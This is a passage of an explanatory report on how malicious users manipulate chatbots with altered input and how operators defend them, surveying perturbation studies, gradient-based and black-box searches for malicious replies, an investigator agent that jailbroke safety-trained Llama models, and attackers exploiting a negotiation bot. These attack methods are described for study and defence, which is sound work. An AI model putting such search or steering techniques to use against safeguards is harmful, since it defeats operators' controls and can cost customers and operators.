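# How malicious users steer chatbots with altered input, and how chatbots can be defended

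## What it means for a chatbot to withstand malicious users

A chatbot is a computer program that converses with people in ordinary language, by text or voice. Companies use chatbots to answer customers' questions, sell goods, change bookings and restore access to lost accounts. The company that runs a chatbot is its operator, and the people who talk to it are its users. An operator can rarely vet users in advance. Most users have a legitimate aim, even if they mistype or misremember things. A malicious user deliberately chooses input to get an output or action that the operator does not intend.

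Altered input was a problem before today's chatbots existed. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, lists early cases from 2004, when researchers showed that spam filters were vulnerable to it, and from 2013, when two groups found an effective way to compute image changes that make a neural network mislabel a picture. Henderson, Sinha and colleagues (2017), in *Ethical Challenges in Data-Driven Dialogue Systems*, tested dialogue systems with misspelled and reworded sentences. Small changes like these are called perturbations. The systems in that test could only produce text, but many current chatbots can also issue a refund or send a password-reset link, so a successful manipulation can cost the operator or another customer money.

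### From a conversation to a reply or an action

Most current chatbots run on a large language model, a neural network trained to continue text. Before the model runs, the operator's software assembles one long text. It starts with the operator's instructions, which set out the chatbot's job, tone and service policy (the written rules on what it may grant, such as who may get a refund). A description of the available tools follows, then the conversation so far, ending with the user's newest message. The software splits this text into tokens, short pieces of text that each have a number, and adds marker tokens to show where each message begins and whose it is. Hugging Face's developer guide *Chat templates* describes a chat as "still just a sequence of tokens", even with these markers. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one and adds it to the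 end, and the cycle repeats until a marker ends the reply.

Chatbots take actions in the same way. OpenAI (2025) illustrates the format for its gpt-oss models with a question about the weather in San Francisco. The model outputs the name of a weather function, the city and a marker that halts generation. The operator's program then runs the function, appends the result (sunny, 20 degrees) to the sequence and restarts the model to produce an answer. An action that the chatbot triggers in another system like this is a tool call. In a shop, the function might cancel an order instead. At the next turn, the software sends the whole conversation through the model again, usually without the model's earlier reasoning, so a sentence from ten turns ago can still affect the outcome.

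The operator's instructions and the user's words therefore reach the model as one stream. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) writes the input as $x = s \,\|\, u$, where $s$ is the operator's text, $u$ is the user's text and $\|$ joins them end to end. The same function converts every token in both texts into the numbers the model computes with. The word "refund" yields the same numbers whether the operator or the user typed it, and only its position and the markers around it give a clue to who did.

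Developers train models to follow those clues. In OpenAI's format, the operator's instructions outrank the user's when the two conflict. However, this ranking is a learned tendency, and an attacker can look for inputs on which it fails. Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) compares language models with the old telephone network, where voices and control commands shared a channel and a caller could whistle commands to the switch. The phone system ended this in the 1980s by sending commands on a separate channel. Databases have a similar remedy, since a programmer can pass along a customer's entry so that the database never executes it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no equivalent because they only predict the next token, and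 that the weakness may never go away completely.

According to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), role labels and delimiters create no hard security boundary. But the survey also describes work on marking regions of text so that a model could take information from them without changing its goals or permissions. Until researchers show that such a design works, an operator has to assume that any sentence in a conversation might alter what the chatbot does.

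### Three kinds of user

An honest noisy user has a legitimate aim but makes typos, uses odd wording or gets a fact wrong, or speech recognition software may transcribe them incorrectly. They typically know nothing about how the system works and send one message, perhaps two or three if the reply is unhelpful. Their errors are random, so they hit a weak point of the chatbot only by accident.

Other users simply ask for something forbidden, such as a refund after the deadline, without any strategy. They may not know the rule, they do not disguise the request, and they usually give up after a refusal or two. A chatbot that applies its policy to plainly worded requests can handle them. The harder problem is that an honest person may send the same words. In the constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic wants Claude to withhold help that could enable a biological weapon even from someone who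 is probably doing vaccine research, because the risk of assisting the rare attacker is too high. In the same document, Anthropic also treats excessive caution as a real harm. A chatbot that refused everybody would be safe from manipulation but useless. A legitimate request that a defence blocks is called a false refusal.

A strategic user plans around the rules and adapts to the chatbot's replies. The aim may be the same late refund, or something larger, such as another person's account. This user may have read the published service policy, compared notes with others and practised on a similar model. Most importantly, the user can try as many times as the operator permits, in a new conversation each time if necessary, and with enough tries a rare failure can become likely to happen at least once. These methods don't require advanced mathematics. NIST describes a commercial detector of fraudulent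 web pages for which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the system had marked as uncertain. They found 100 deliberate evasions, which attackers had made by cropping, masking and blurring images rather than by optimisation.

Attackers also differ in what they can see. A white-box attacker can read the model's internal weights and use them to calculate which change to an input will do the most damage. A black-box attacker sees only the system's outputs and has to learn from those. Other attackers have partial knowledge of the model. Customers of a company's chatbot are nearly always black-box attackers, but this gives the operator limited protection, because an attack computed on a freely downloadable model sometimes works on a closed one too. In an older survey, *Chatbot Security and Privacy in the Age of Personal Assistants*, Ye and Li point out that keeping a model secret does stop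 direct white-box attacks, but they call overreliance on secrecy bad practice and suggest also making an attack need so many queries that it becomes impractical.

### Average-case and worst-case robustness

These differences between users call for two measures of robustness. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the chatbot fails on input $x$, where failing means giving an output or taking an action that the operator forbids. For honest users, the natural measure is the expected failure

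$$R_{\text{avg}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[\,p(x)\,]$$

where $D$ is the distribution of inputs that honest users actually send. Common phrasings count for a lot and rare ones for almost nothing. For an attacker, the relevant figure is the worst-case failure

$$R_{\text{worst}} = \max_{x \in A}\; p(x)$$

where $A$ is the set of inputs that the attacker can choose. How often honest people use a phrasing has no influence on this number.

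Both formulas adapt definitions for classifiers from *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2019). Those definitions keep the attacker within a small distance of a genuine input, then average the worst-case loss over all genuine inputs. The distance limit makes sense for a picture that should still look like a stop sign, but it fits a chatbot poorly, since a customer has no original message to stay close to and may type anything that fits in the box.

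The two measures can differ greatly. In an invented example, a shop accepts returns for 30 days, and a customer bought a jacket 45 days ago. The customer can ask for a refund in ten ways, all truthful, and the chatbot should decline each time.

| Phrasing of the request | Honest messages per 1,000 | Chance of a wrongful refund | Expected wrongful refunds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain question | 340 | 0% | 0.0 |
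| Direct request | 250 | 1% | 2.5 |
| Short fragment without a verb | 150 | 1% | 1.5 |
| Direct request with two typing errors | 100 | 2% | 2.0 |
| Long, polite account of the purchase | 60 | 2% | 1.2 |
| Complaint in capital letters | 40 | 3% | 1.2 |
| Request in another language | 30 | 4% | 1.2 |
| Question about store credit, then a refund | 20 | 5% | 1.0 |
| Formal letter | 9 | 10% | 0.9 |
| Request laid out like a form | 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
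| **All honest messages** | **1,000** | | **12.4** |

Expected failure is 1.24%, which many operators would accept. Worst-case failure is 90%, and a strategic user who discovers the last phrasing, the form-like request, will use nothing else. A tester who draws 200 messages at random from honest traffic has about an 82% chance of never seeing that phrasing. Eliminating the weakness would cut worst-case failure from 90% to 10%, but expected failure only from 1.24% to 1.15%. An operator who watches only expected failure has little reason to make the repair and is unlikely to notice that it worked.

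The quality of real models' answers can be much lower for the worst wording of a request than on average. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (Cao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) tested models on everyday requests, each reworded ten ways, with people checking the rewordings for meaning and fluency. A judge model then compared the answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. Llama-2-70b-chat, an open model from Meta, had an average win rate of 29.2%, but only 9.4% on the worst wording of each request. The worst wordings differed almost entirely among the seven models, and the researchers found no reliable way to predict them.

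Those models are now outdated, and results since then are mixed. *RoParQ* (2025) found that larger models are usually steadier across rewordings, though gaps persist. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tested four models on 262 questions about whether to attend first to a living subject or to an object, with one machine-written rewording of each, and found no statistically reliable shift in their choices. This is reassuring for honest users but settles little about attackers, who search for a bad wording instead of drawing one at random, and the paper makes no claim about arbitrary rewordings. Progress on the worst case also seems slow. In *Same Question, Different Words* (2025), training against the most damaging rewordings raised the worst-case win rate by 0.5 to 4 percentage points over ordinary fine-tuning. All of these experiments measure helpfulness or consistency, and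 none involves a user trying to break a rule, so they bear on security only by analogy.

Nobody can calculate $R_{\text{worst}}$ exactly for a real chatbot, because there are far too many possible messages. Testers instead report an attack success rate, which is either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of goals that the attacker achieves within a stated number of attempts. A low rate may mean that the system is strong or that the testers did not search hard enough. NIST warns that evaluations can underestimate what attackers with more time, resources or luck will find.

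### What a user can alter

The set $A$ covers more than typing errors. A user of a chatbot can alter the following:

- Spelling. A user can swap letters, substitute symbols or write in a simple code. Such changes can work because a model's general training covers many unusual forms of text that its safety training does not, so the model can process the request without refusing it.
- Wording. The same request can appear with synonyms, in a less common language or as part of a role-play.
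- Claimed facts. A customer can give a false purchase date or invent a promise by a member of staff. Unless the chatbot looks the matter up, it has only the customer's word.
- Claimed identity. Anyone can type that they own an account or work for the company.
- The order of turns. A user can open with harmless questions and approach the real goal in small steps, each of which builds on earlier replies. Researchers have automated this with a second language model that produces the messages.
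- Feedback. Where a system learns from ratings or conversations, a user can submit dishonest ones and change how it later responds to everybody else. Xu and colleagues class this as poisoning, because it alters the training data, and distinguish it from evasion, in which the trained model stays fixed and only the input changes.

In each of these cases, the user is manipulating the chatbot. Indirect prompt injection is a separate problem, in which a third party hides instructions in a document or web page that the system later processes. David C gives the example of a job applicant who puts hidden text in a CV so that a recruiter's software approves it. The user in that case is the recruiter, who is the victim. The shared stream of text makes both attacks possible, but their remedies partly differ, and attacks by third parties are outside the scope of this report.

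### Where a defence can act

A developer or operator can intervene at six places:

- In training, the developer can use attacks made against the model to teach it to resist them, which is known as adversarial training.
- In the instructions, the operator can mark off the user's text and tell the model to treat it with care.
- At the input and output, a safeguard classifier, which is a separate model, can block messages or replies that it classes as harmful.
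- At the tool call, ordinary program code can reject an action that breaks the service policy, whatever text the model has produced.
- Between attempts, the operator can cap the number of retries or suspend an account after repeated failures.
- Before any further learning, the operator can filter dishonest feedback out of the data.

Training, instructions and classifiers all rely on a model's learned behaviour, so they make failure less likely but can't rule it out. NIST adds that classifiers can themselves be attacked and may fail on the same inputs as the model they protect. It also reports a trade-off between robustness and accuracy in classifiers trained to resist attacks, which is one reason to count false refusals as well as prevented attacks.

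Limits on tool calls are more reliable, and David C recommends putting more of the effort there. He cites a simple rule from an online discussion that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. A shop's chatbot would then be able to do only what the customer it is talking to could already do on the website. The rule does not stop a chatbot from making a false promise or producing harmful text. Code also can only check what the company has on record, such as a purchase date. It often cannot check a customer's account of why a parcel arrived late, so the operator has to rely on the model's judgement or a member of staff.

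## Misspelled, reworded and machine-searched inputs to early dialogue models

Between 2017 and 2020, researchers tested dialogue models with altered input in two ways. Some made small changes to ordinary messages and measured how much the replies changed. Others chose a reply in advance and ran a program to search for an input that would produce it. The models were small neural networks trained to imitate recorded conversations, and they had not been further trained to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests. Most had a sequence-to-sequence design, in which an encoder turns the message into numbers and a decoder uses them to produce a reply word by word.

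### Single-character edits and paraphrases

Henderson and colleagues tested two retrieval models, which select an existing reply instead of composing one. One was trained on Reddit discussions about films and the other on Reddit discussions about politics. For each model, the researchers took 20 base sentences and made 1,000 edited versions of each sentence by removing, replacing or inserting a single character. They also wrote six paraphrases of each sentence.

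To measure how much the replies changed, the researchers compared sentences using word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words with similar uses. They averaged the embeddings in each sentence and scored the similarity between two averages, with 1 meaning that they point in the same direction. In the film model, sentences with a one-character edit had an average similarity of 0.93 to the originals, but the replies had a similarity of only 0.67. The politics model's replies changed less, with a similarity of 0.75 for inputs at 0.94. Paraphrasing the inputs changed the replies about as much. In one case, the film model called *Inside Out* hilarious, but when the researchers dropped a letter from the title, it returned a reply from someone who had not found the film funny.

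The replies clearly depended on details that a human reader would overlook. It is less clear whether they got worse, because liking and disliking a film are both reasonable responses, and the experiment did not measure how much two good replies to the same message would normally differ. The scores are also averages over thousands of edits, so they don't show how much the worst edit changed a reply, or whether a user could control how the reply changed.

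### Over-sensitivity and over-stability

*Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models* (Niu and Bansal, 2018) separates input changes that should leave a model's reply alone from those that should alter it. A model is over-sensitive if its reply changes when the user's meaning has not, and over-stable if its reply stays the same when the meaning has changed. Both faults need testing, because a program that answers "I don't know" to everything would get a perfect score on a test for over-sensitivity alone.

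Their main data came from chat logs of people giving and receiving technical support for the Ubuntu operating system. They compared the technical verbs in each model reply with those in the human's actual reply, using an F1 score with a maximum of 100. This score combines the share of the model's verbs that were in the human reply with the share of the human's verbs that the model reproduced. The table gives these scores for VHRED, one of the two models they tested on this task.

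| Change to the message | Example or description | Before retraining | After retraining on this change |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| None | | 5.94 | |
| *Reply should stay the same* | | | |
| Swapped neighbouring words | "want you to go" becomes "want to you go" | 6.10 | 6.47 |
| Dropped common words | "ate the carrot" becomes "ate carrot" | 5.49 | 6.23 |
| Substituted synonyms | "bought a bike" becomes "purchased a bicycle" | 5.38 | 6.39 |
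| Machine paraphrase | A second model rewrites the whole sentence | 4.25 | 5.89 |
| Grammar errors | Wrong verb forms and plurals | 5.60 | 5.93 |
| *Reply should change* | | | |
| Added negation | "I want" becomes "I don't want" | 6.06 | 5.01 |
| Antonym | "install" becomes "uninstall" | 5.85 | 5.43 |

VHRED had both faults. Machine paraphrases cut its score by 28%, while reversing a message's meaning through negation made no statistically significant difference. The other model, which had a reward for avoiding dull replies, showed much the same pattern. Its score fell from 5.67 to 4.47 with machine paraphrases but was still 5.61 with negation.

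The scores should be read with some caution. They are very low throughout, partly because a support question has many good answers and the scoring uses only one. Human raters gave the machine paraphrases an average of 3.26 out of 5 for quality, and some paraphrases left out information, so lost content may explain part of the largest drop. Niu and Bansal made all their changes without looking at the models' outputs, so their test covers noise and crude tampering but not a strategic user.

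#### Why DynoNet looked robust

The clearest case of over-stability was a model called DynoNet, which was tested on a different task. Two copies of the model each had a private list of entries, such as people with their schools and employers, and had to find the one entry that was on both lists. At each turn, a copy could either write a message or select an entry as its guess, which the other copy could see. None of the changes that had worked on the Ubuntu models affected DynoNet, a result that could be mistaken for robustness.

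Niu and Bansal then replaced the messages with random words. The two agents still found the shared entry 82% of the time, compared with 94% for normal messages. When the researchers randomised everything except the names of entities (schools, companies and so on), the success rate was 95%. DynoNet was therefore getting its information from the names and the visible guesses. The other words had no measurable effect on its success, so it could tolerate any typing error outside a name.

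This robustness offers little protection against a malicious user, who can alter the part of the input that the model relies on. Replacing the names with misleading ones cut the success rate to 77%. Even that figure overstates how well the language component performed, since the pair could still rely on the guesses. In customer service, over-stability could also hurt honest users. A chatbot that responds to "cancel" and an order number but ignores "don't" might cancel an order the customer wants to keep.

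#### What retraining gained

Niu and Bansal next used the altered messages for adversarial training. When a change should not affect the reply, they paired the altered message with the original human reply and continued ordinary training. This brought the score for machine paraphrases back to 5.89, close to the 5.94 for unaltered messages. Training on all five of these changes together also raised the score on unaltered messages to 6.74. Human judges preferred the retrained model's replies in 49% of 100 comparisons and the original model's in 28%.

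Where the reply should change, there was no correct new reply to train on. The researchers instead added a penalty for each example:

$$\max\bigl(0,\; M + \log P(t \mid a) - \log P(t \mid s)\bigr)$$

Here $t$ is the human reply, $s$ the original message, $a$ the altered message and $M$ a margin, set to 0.1. The penalty disappears once the human reply is about 11% more probable after the original message than after the altered one. As intended, the F1 score for negated messages fell from 6.06 to 5.01. But the training only taught the model to move away from the old reply, and an irrelevant answer would have lowered the score just as well as a correct one. The result therefore shows that the model became responsive to negation, but doesn't show that it handled negation properly.

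Niu and Bansal made VHRED less sensitive to grammar errors without adversarial training. Their version split words into smaller pieces, so that "cakes" became "cake" and "s". Grammar errors lowered the original model's score significantly, from 5.94 to 5.60. The new version's score fell from 5.99 to 5.86, which was not a significant drop.

### Searching with access to the model's weights

In *Detecting egregious responses in neural sequence-to-sequence models*, He and Glass (2018) tested whether someone could get a particular reply on purpose, which random changes cannot show. They wrote lists of sentences that a well-behaved system should never produce, such as insults and threats, and searched for inputs that would trigger them. They had white-box access, so they could compute gradients, which show how a small change in each input number would affect the probability of the target sentence.

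With images, an attacker can simply follow the gradient, because a pixel can become slightly brighter. Words do not allow this. When He and Glass treated the input as continuous numbers, they found inputs that produced up to 95% of ordinary target replies and 7.2% of malicious ones. But these inputs did not correspond to real words, and in the version of the experiment where they rounded the numbers to actual words, every success disappeared. Their final algorithm therefore kept to real words at every step:

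1. Start with a random sequence of words.
2. At one position, use the gradient to shortlist the 100 words that look most likely to help.
3. Try each of them in the model and keep the best.
4. Go on to the next position, and sweep through the sentence until nothing improves.

The quantity to minimise was

$$L(x; y) = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m} \log P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x) + \lambda R(x)$$

where $x$ is the input, $y$ the target sentence and $m$ its length. The first term is small when the model gives each word of the target a high probability. $R(x)$ is large when the input is not fluent English, and setting $\lambda$ to zero allows gibberish. With up to 50 sweeps, ten random starts and inputs of up to 15 words, the search could test as many as 750,000 candidates for one target.

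He and Glass ran the search on models trained on Ubuntu support chats, on Switchboard (a collection of polite telephone conversations) and on film subtitles. The table shows the share of targets that the search reached on their stronger type of model. Under greedy decoding, the model always outputs the most probable next word. Under sampling, it picks words at random according to their probabilities. For sampling, He and Glass counted a target as reached if its words were, on average, at least as probable as those in genuine replies from the test data.

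| Training data | Ordinary replies | Malicious, greedy decoding | Malicious, sampling, fluent input | Random words |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ubuntu | 82.8% | 0% | 49.2% | 0% |
| Switchboard | 100% | 0% | 19.6% | 0% |
| Film subtitles | 100% | 6.6% | 60.8% | 0% |

*For ordinary replies, the Ubuntu figure is for greedy decoding and the other two use a sampling criterion.*

The first column shows that the search worked when a suitable input existed. Its failures on malicious targets under greedy decoding are therefore some evidence of real resistance, though a better search might have succeeded. For a toy model with inputs of only six characters, He and Glass could calculate the worst case exactly, which is rarely possible. They tried every possible input, about 1.3 billion of them, and none produced any of 500 malicious strings.

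The sampling figures are much less alarming than they look. For one of the Ubuntu models, the threshold is a probability of about 1.9% per word. The threat "i will kill you" has four words and an end marker, so a hit means only that the whole sentence has a probability of at least about 1 in 380 million. A genuine reply of the same length is typically just as improbable, because there are so many possible replies. The comparison is therefore a fair test of what the model had learned, but a user who requested new replies all day would almost certainly never see the threat. The hit rates also fell sharply, to 10.2%, 0% and 9.8%, when every word had to pass the threshold.

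He and Glass explained the malicious sentences as a side effect of ordinary learning, because the training never showed the model what not to say. Ubuntu users often discuss "killing" a process, meaning stopping a program, and a model that generalises from such discussions can assign a fairly high probability to a threat. More than 70% of the Ubuntu targets that passed the stricter test did not appear in the training data.

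He and Glass based their defence on this diagnosis. In *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation* (2019), they searched for an input that triggered a malicious reply, lowered the probability of that reply to it, and then took a step of ordinary training to preserve the model's other abilities. They repeated the search against the updated model in each of 20 rounds. For the Ubuntu model, the hit rate on 500 unseen targets fell from 12.6% to 2%, and to zero when they added 2,000 paraphrases of the training targets. For the film-subtitle model, it fell from 36.6% to 12.2%, and to 6% with the paraphrases. More than 90% of the model's ten most probable replies to normal messages stayed the same.

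This was a good result for an early defence, but the unseen targets closely resembled the trained ones. For example, the training list contained "you are broken" and the test list contained "are you broken". Because He and Glass also used the same search algorithm for training and testing, the experiment does not show how well the model would have resisted a different attacker.

### Searching through replies alone

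In *Say What I Want*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2019) tried to get chosen replies from a black-box dialogue model without using its gradients. The model had been trained on 2.5 million Twitter exchanges. They built a second network, the Reverse Dialogue Generator, which takes the desired reply and outputs a message that might produce it.

To get training data, they sent 160,000 Twitter posts to the target model, recorded its replies and swapped each pair around, so that the generator learned to predict the post from the reply. They then improved it by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a high reward. The reward here was

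$$R = \cos(\bar{e}_{O}, \bar{e}_{O^*})$$

where $\bar{e}_{O}$ is the average word embedding of the actual reply and $\bar{e}_{O^*}$ that of the desired one. The researchers set any reward below 0.5 to zero. At test time, the generator proposed 50 or 200 messages for each target, and they sent all of these to the model and kept the best. An attempt counted as a success if the similarity exceeded a chosen threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the success rate was about 80% to 100%, and the messages were fluent, unlike many of He and Glass's triggers.

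However, 0.5 is a low bar. When the targets were real tweets of four to six words, sending the model the message that had originally prompted each tweet already gave an average similarity of 0.518. For targets of seven to ten words, the average was 0.566. The best of 200 generated messages raised these averages to 0.694 and 0.726, a real improvement but far from full control. Negation also barely changes the score. One target was about just trying to be a good person, and a reply that began "i'm not" and went on about being a better person scored 0.952. Niu and Bansal had found the same problem a year earlier, when a similar measure gave negated Ubuntu conversations a similarity of 0.96 to the originals. Liu and colleagues did not test malicious targets in this experiment.

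They did so in a second one. Liu, Derr and colleagues (2020), in *Chat as Expected*, trained a fresh search for each target instead of a reusable generator, and one of their tasks was to make a reply contain a given word. The reward for an input $S$ was

$$R(S) = \max_t \Bigl(p_t(w^*) - \max_{w \neq w^*} p_t(w)\Bigr)$$

where $p_t(w)$ is the probability of word $w$ at position $t$ in the reply and $w^*$ is the target word. The reward is positive when the target is the most probable word at some position. This makes for an efficient search, but it requires the model's output probabilities. A customer who sees only the text of a reply could not calculate it, so the word task is not a black-box attack in the strict sense.

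The search succeeded for 65% of 200 common words and 30% of 50 malicious or obscene ones, even though it could try more inputs for the malicious words. Based on the paper's settings, it could test up to 6,250 inputs for a common word (125 per round for 50 rounds) and 25,000 for a malicious one (250 per round for 100 rounds). Successful searches took an average of about 13 rounds for common words and 39 for malicious ones, or up to roughly 1,600 and 9,700 inputs. With equal limits, the gap in success rates would have been at least as wide.

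The common words came from the 800 most frequent in a Twitter collection, and swear words are probably rarer, so this gap may simply mean that the model was less likely to produce them. It should not be read as resistance to malice, because the model had no training that marked some words as forbidden. A reply can also contain a listed word without being harmful, as in the Ubuntu conversations about killing processes.

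In the same paper's second task, where the goal was again a similar reply, the search did somewhat better than the Reverse Dialogue Generator. The average similarity for real tweets was between 0.69 and 0.75, depending on length. With a threshold of 0.8, the search reached only 34.5% of targets of one to three words, even though the model had produced these targets as replies to other inputs.

### How far an attacker could aim

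Tests with random errors showed that these models were fragile, and the searches showed that an attacker could exploit this to steer a reply. The two kinds of experiment measured slightly different weaknesses, however. Henderson and colleagues made small changes to ordinary messages, while the searches could use any words, so a model could withstand typing errors and still produce a threat in response to some other input. No study in this group compared random and searched inputs on the same model, with the same number of attempts and the same definition of success.

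*Say What I Want* comes closest to making such a comparison. For real targets of one to three words, the original human message gave an average similarity of 0.439. A single message from the fully trained generator gave 0.486, the best of 50 gave 0.599, and the best of 200 gave 0.621. Most of the gain therefore came from keeping the best of many attempts rather than from learning to write a better message. Limiting retries would have removed much of this attacker's advantage, and the 160,000 preparatory messages would also have been easy for an operator to notice.

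The attacker also could not elicit every reply. He and Glass's search found inputs that produced most ordinary replies, few or no malicious ones under greedy decoding, and no random strings of words under any criterion. It could elicit sentences that the model was already likely to produce, which is a serious problem if the training data is full of abuse but less so if the data is polite.

### What still holds for instruction-trained models

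Over-sensitivity has become less severe, though researchers disagree about how much of it remains. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven language models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates and concluded that much of the reported sensitivity came from the scoring. Rigid answer matching marks a correct answer as wrong if it uses a synonym. The same objection applies to Niu and Bansal's F1 scores, which compared each reply with a single human answer.

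The problem persists despite better scoring. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) found that stronger models handled surface changes well when the meaning stayed the same, but every model got worse under some kind of change. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model at the time but since superseded, lost about as much accuracy from word-level changes as open models did. Machine paraphrases did comparatively little harm in that test and sometimes helped, whereas in 2018 they had done the most damage. Small models remain fragile. In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) swapped names or rewrote numbers in school mathematics problems, and three open models with seven or eight billion parameters changed between 28.8% and 45.1% of their answers. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) found that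 size alone does not guarantee robustness, as word substitutions caused significant losses in nearly all the models it covered.

The lesson about retraining also holds only in part. Niu and Bansal succeeded by training on the specific changes they later tested. In its review of the field, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) concludes that standard instruction training raises average scores but leaves most of the sensitivity to wording in place. *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (2026) considers it unclear how further training on a specific task affects this sensitivity, because most earlier studies compared different models instead of the same model before and after training.

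Over-stability has been more persistent. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) gave leading models of mid-2025 a set of 50 well-known programming problems and altered the descriptions step by step. When they reversed a key word, such as "max" to "min", 46% of the resulting programs still solved the original problem. The other 54% failed its tests, which the researchers took as a sign that the model had responded to the change. When they instead deleted more and more of the description, 85% of programs still passed.

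Much of this stability depended on the name of the function the model had to write, which often revealed the task. With a neutral name, the share of programs that responded to a reversed word rose from 54% to 66%. The name played a similar role to the entity names in DynoNet, although these models clearly made some use of the other words too. Versions with extra reasoning were no more responsive. The test can overstate adaptation, since a broken program also fails the original tests. Famous problems with memorised solutions probably make over-stability look more common than it would be in a customer's request.

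Machine search has changed the most. He and Glass could not get their models to output a single random string, but an instruction-trained model will usually repeat a harmless sentence if the user asks it to. This was a nuisance for Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) when they trained a language model to search for inputs in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*. The model kept settling on requests to repeat the target, so they had to penalise strategies it had already found in order to get new ones. Getting a chatbot to output a chosen sentence is therefore no longer much of a test. The interesting targets are now replies that the developer has trained the model not to give, and the models of 2018 had no such training.

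Li and colleagues' method otherwise closely resembles the Reverse Dialogue Generator. They collected a model's responses to many prompts, trained the investigator to predict the prompt from the response, and then rewarded prompts that made the desired response more probable. On part of AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, the attack success rate was 100% against Llama-3.1 8B and 98% against the larger Llama-3.3 70B. Both are open models from 2024, so the figures do not apply to the best current systems. But both models had received safety training, and the search produced readable prompts that a filter for gibberish would miss. In 2020, a search with up to 25,000 test inputs per word had made a model with no safety training produce only 15 of 50 malicious words.

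## A negotiation bot against opponents trained to exploit it

The searches described so far targeted a single reply, but a negotiation takes several turns, and an attacker has to adapt to what the bot has just said. Damage is also easy to measure, because both sides finish with a score. In *Evaluating and Enhancing the Robustness of Dialogue Systems*, Cheng, Wei and Hsieh (2019) built opponents to exploit a bargaining bot and then trained the bot to resist them. The bot was a small network from 2017, so its scores are only of historical interest, but researchers still use the same kind of training on language models.

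### The item-splitting game

The bot and its game come from *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), a project at Facebook's AI laboratory. Two players see the same pool of five to seven books, hats and balls, and have to agree on who gets what. Each player has private values for the items, and the whole pool is worth 10 points to each player. Some items have value for both players, so they can't both score 10. The players chat in ordinary English until one of them ends the conversation, and then each separately enters the split they think they agreed on. If the entries conflict, both score zero. After ten turns they may also give up without a deal, in which case both score zero.

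Lewis and colleagues collected 5,808 of these conversations between people and trained a network to imitate them. The network compromised too readily, so they used reinforcement learning to train a second version, which practised against a fixed copy of the first with its score as the reward. Both versions have a speaking module that writes the messages and a decision module that processes the finished conversation and outputs the bot's claim. The claim may not match what the bot agreed to in the conversation.

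Ordinary people already did slightly better than the reinforcement-trained bot, averaging 5.0 points to its 4.3, with failed deals counted as zero. They believed they were bargaining with another person, so they had no reason to look for flaws in a machine. Their 0.7-point lead is therefore a rough baseline for users without malice.

### The worst score against any opponent

Cheng and colleagues define the robustness of a bot as its worst performance against any feasible opponent. In symbols, the robustness of a bot $A$ is

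$$\min_{A'}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,S_A(A, A')\,]$$

where $A'$ is an opponent and $S_A$ is the score that $A$ gets against it, averaged over many games. This applies the idea of worst-case failure to a whole strategy instead of a single input. Any one attack only sets an upper limit: if an opponent holds the bot to an average of 3 points, its robustness is 3 or less.

The attackers in the experiments pursued a slightly different goal. Their reward was

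$$r = S_{\text{adv}} - S_{\text{bot}}$$

which is the attacker's own score minus the bot's, or its advantage, on a scale from −10 to 10. Because the players value the items differently, one player's gain need not be the other's loss. An attacker can therefore raise its advantage by finding better deals for itself, without making the bot any worse off.

Cheng and colleagues also changed how a game ends. The attacker made no claim of its own and received whatever the bot left unclaimed, so every attacked game ended in agreement. This is a reasonable model of a shop whose software carries out whatever the chatbot enters. In the original game, however, the attacker would have had to predict the bot's claim, and both sides would have lost all their points if it predicted wrongly.

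### Learning from the bot's claims

The black-box attacker learned its strategy through reinforcement learning, using only the bot's messages and final claims. Training gave words near the end of a game more credit for the result.

One of the resulting games shows what the attacker learned. The pool held one book, four hats and one ball. After each side had asked for the hats and at least one ball, the attacker wrote "take book you get rest". This would naturally mean that the attacker would keep the book and the bot would get everything else, an excellent offer for the bot. The bot agreed, but its decision module then claimed only the book.

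| Split | Attacker's points | Bot's points |
|---|---:|---:|
| As offered: attacker gets the book, bot gets four hats and the ball | 1 | 8 |
| As claimed: attacker gets four hats and the ball, bot gets the book | 9 | 2 |

The attacker found a wording that the decision module misinterpreted, rather than persuading the bot to accept a bad offer. The change to the ending matters because under the original rules, an opponent who stood by the offer would also have claimed the book, and both would have scored zero. To profit under those rules, an attacker would have had to expect the mistake and enter a claim that contradicted its own offer.

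Cheng and colleagues also tried a less demanding black-box method. They saved the closing lines of successful games and reused them in new ones. This did worse than no attack, probably because the items, values and earlier messages differed from game to game. A user who found a line that worked against this bot could not simply have passed it on for others to use.

### Attacks calculated from the weights

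A white-box attacker could do more, because it could calculate how the bot would respond to a message before sending it. It took a message from an ordinary negotiating bot and searched for up to two word replacements that would lead to a better split. Cheng and colleagues used this search in three ways:

- The early-closing attack looks for a message that makes the bot end the conversation at once and then claim too little.
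- The lower-demand attack looks for a message that makes the bot ask for less in its next reply. The attacker then ends the conversation itself.
- The timed attack tries both methods at every turn. If neither would work yet, it sends an ordinary message, or in another version one of the saved closing lines, and tries again at the next turn.

The altered messages were slightly unnatural but still readable. In one game, the bot asked for the balls and the book, which together were worth all 10 of its points. After a single altered message, it ended the conversation and claimed nothing.

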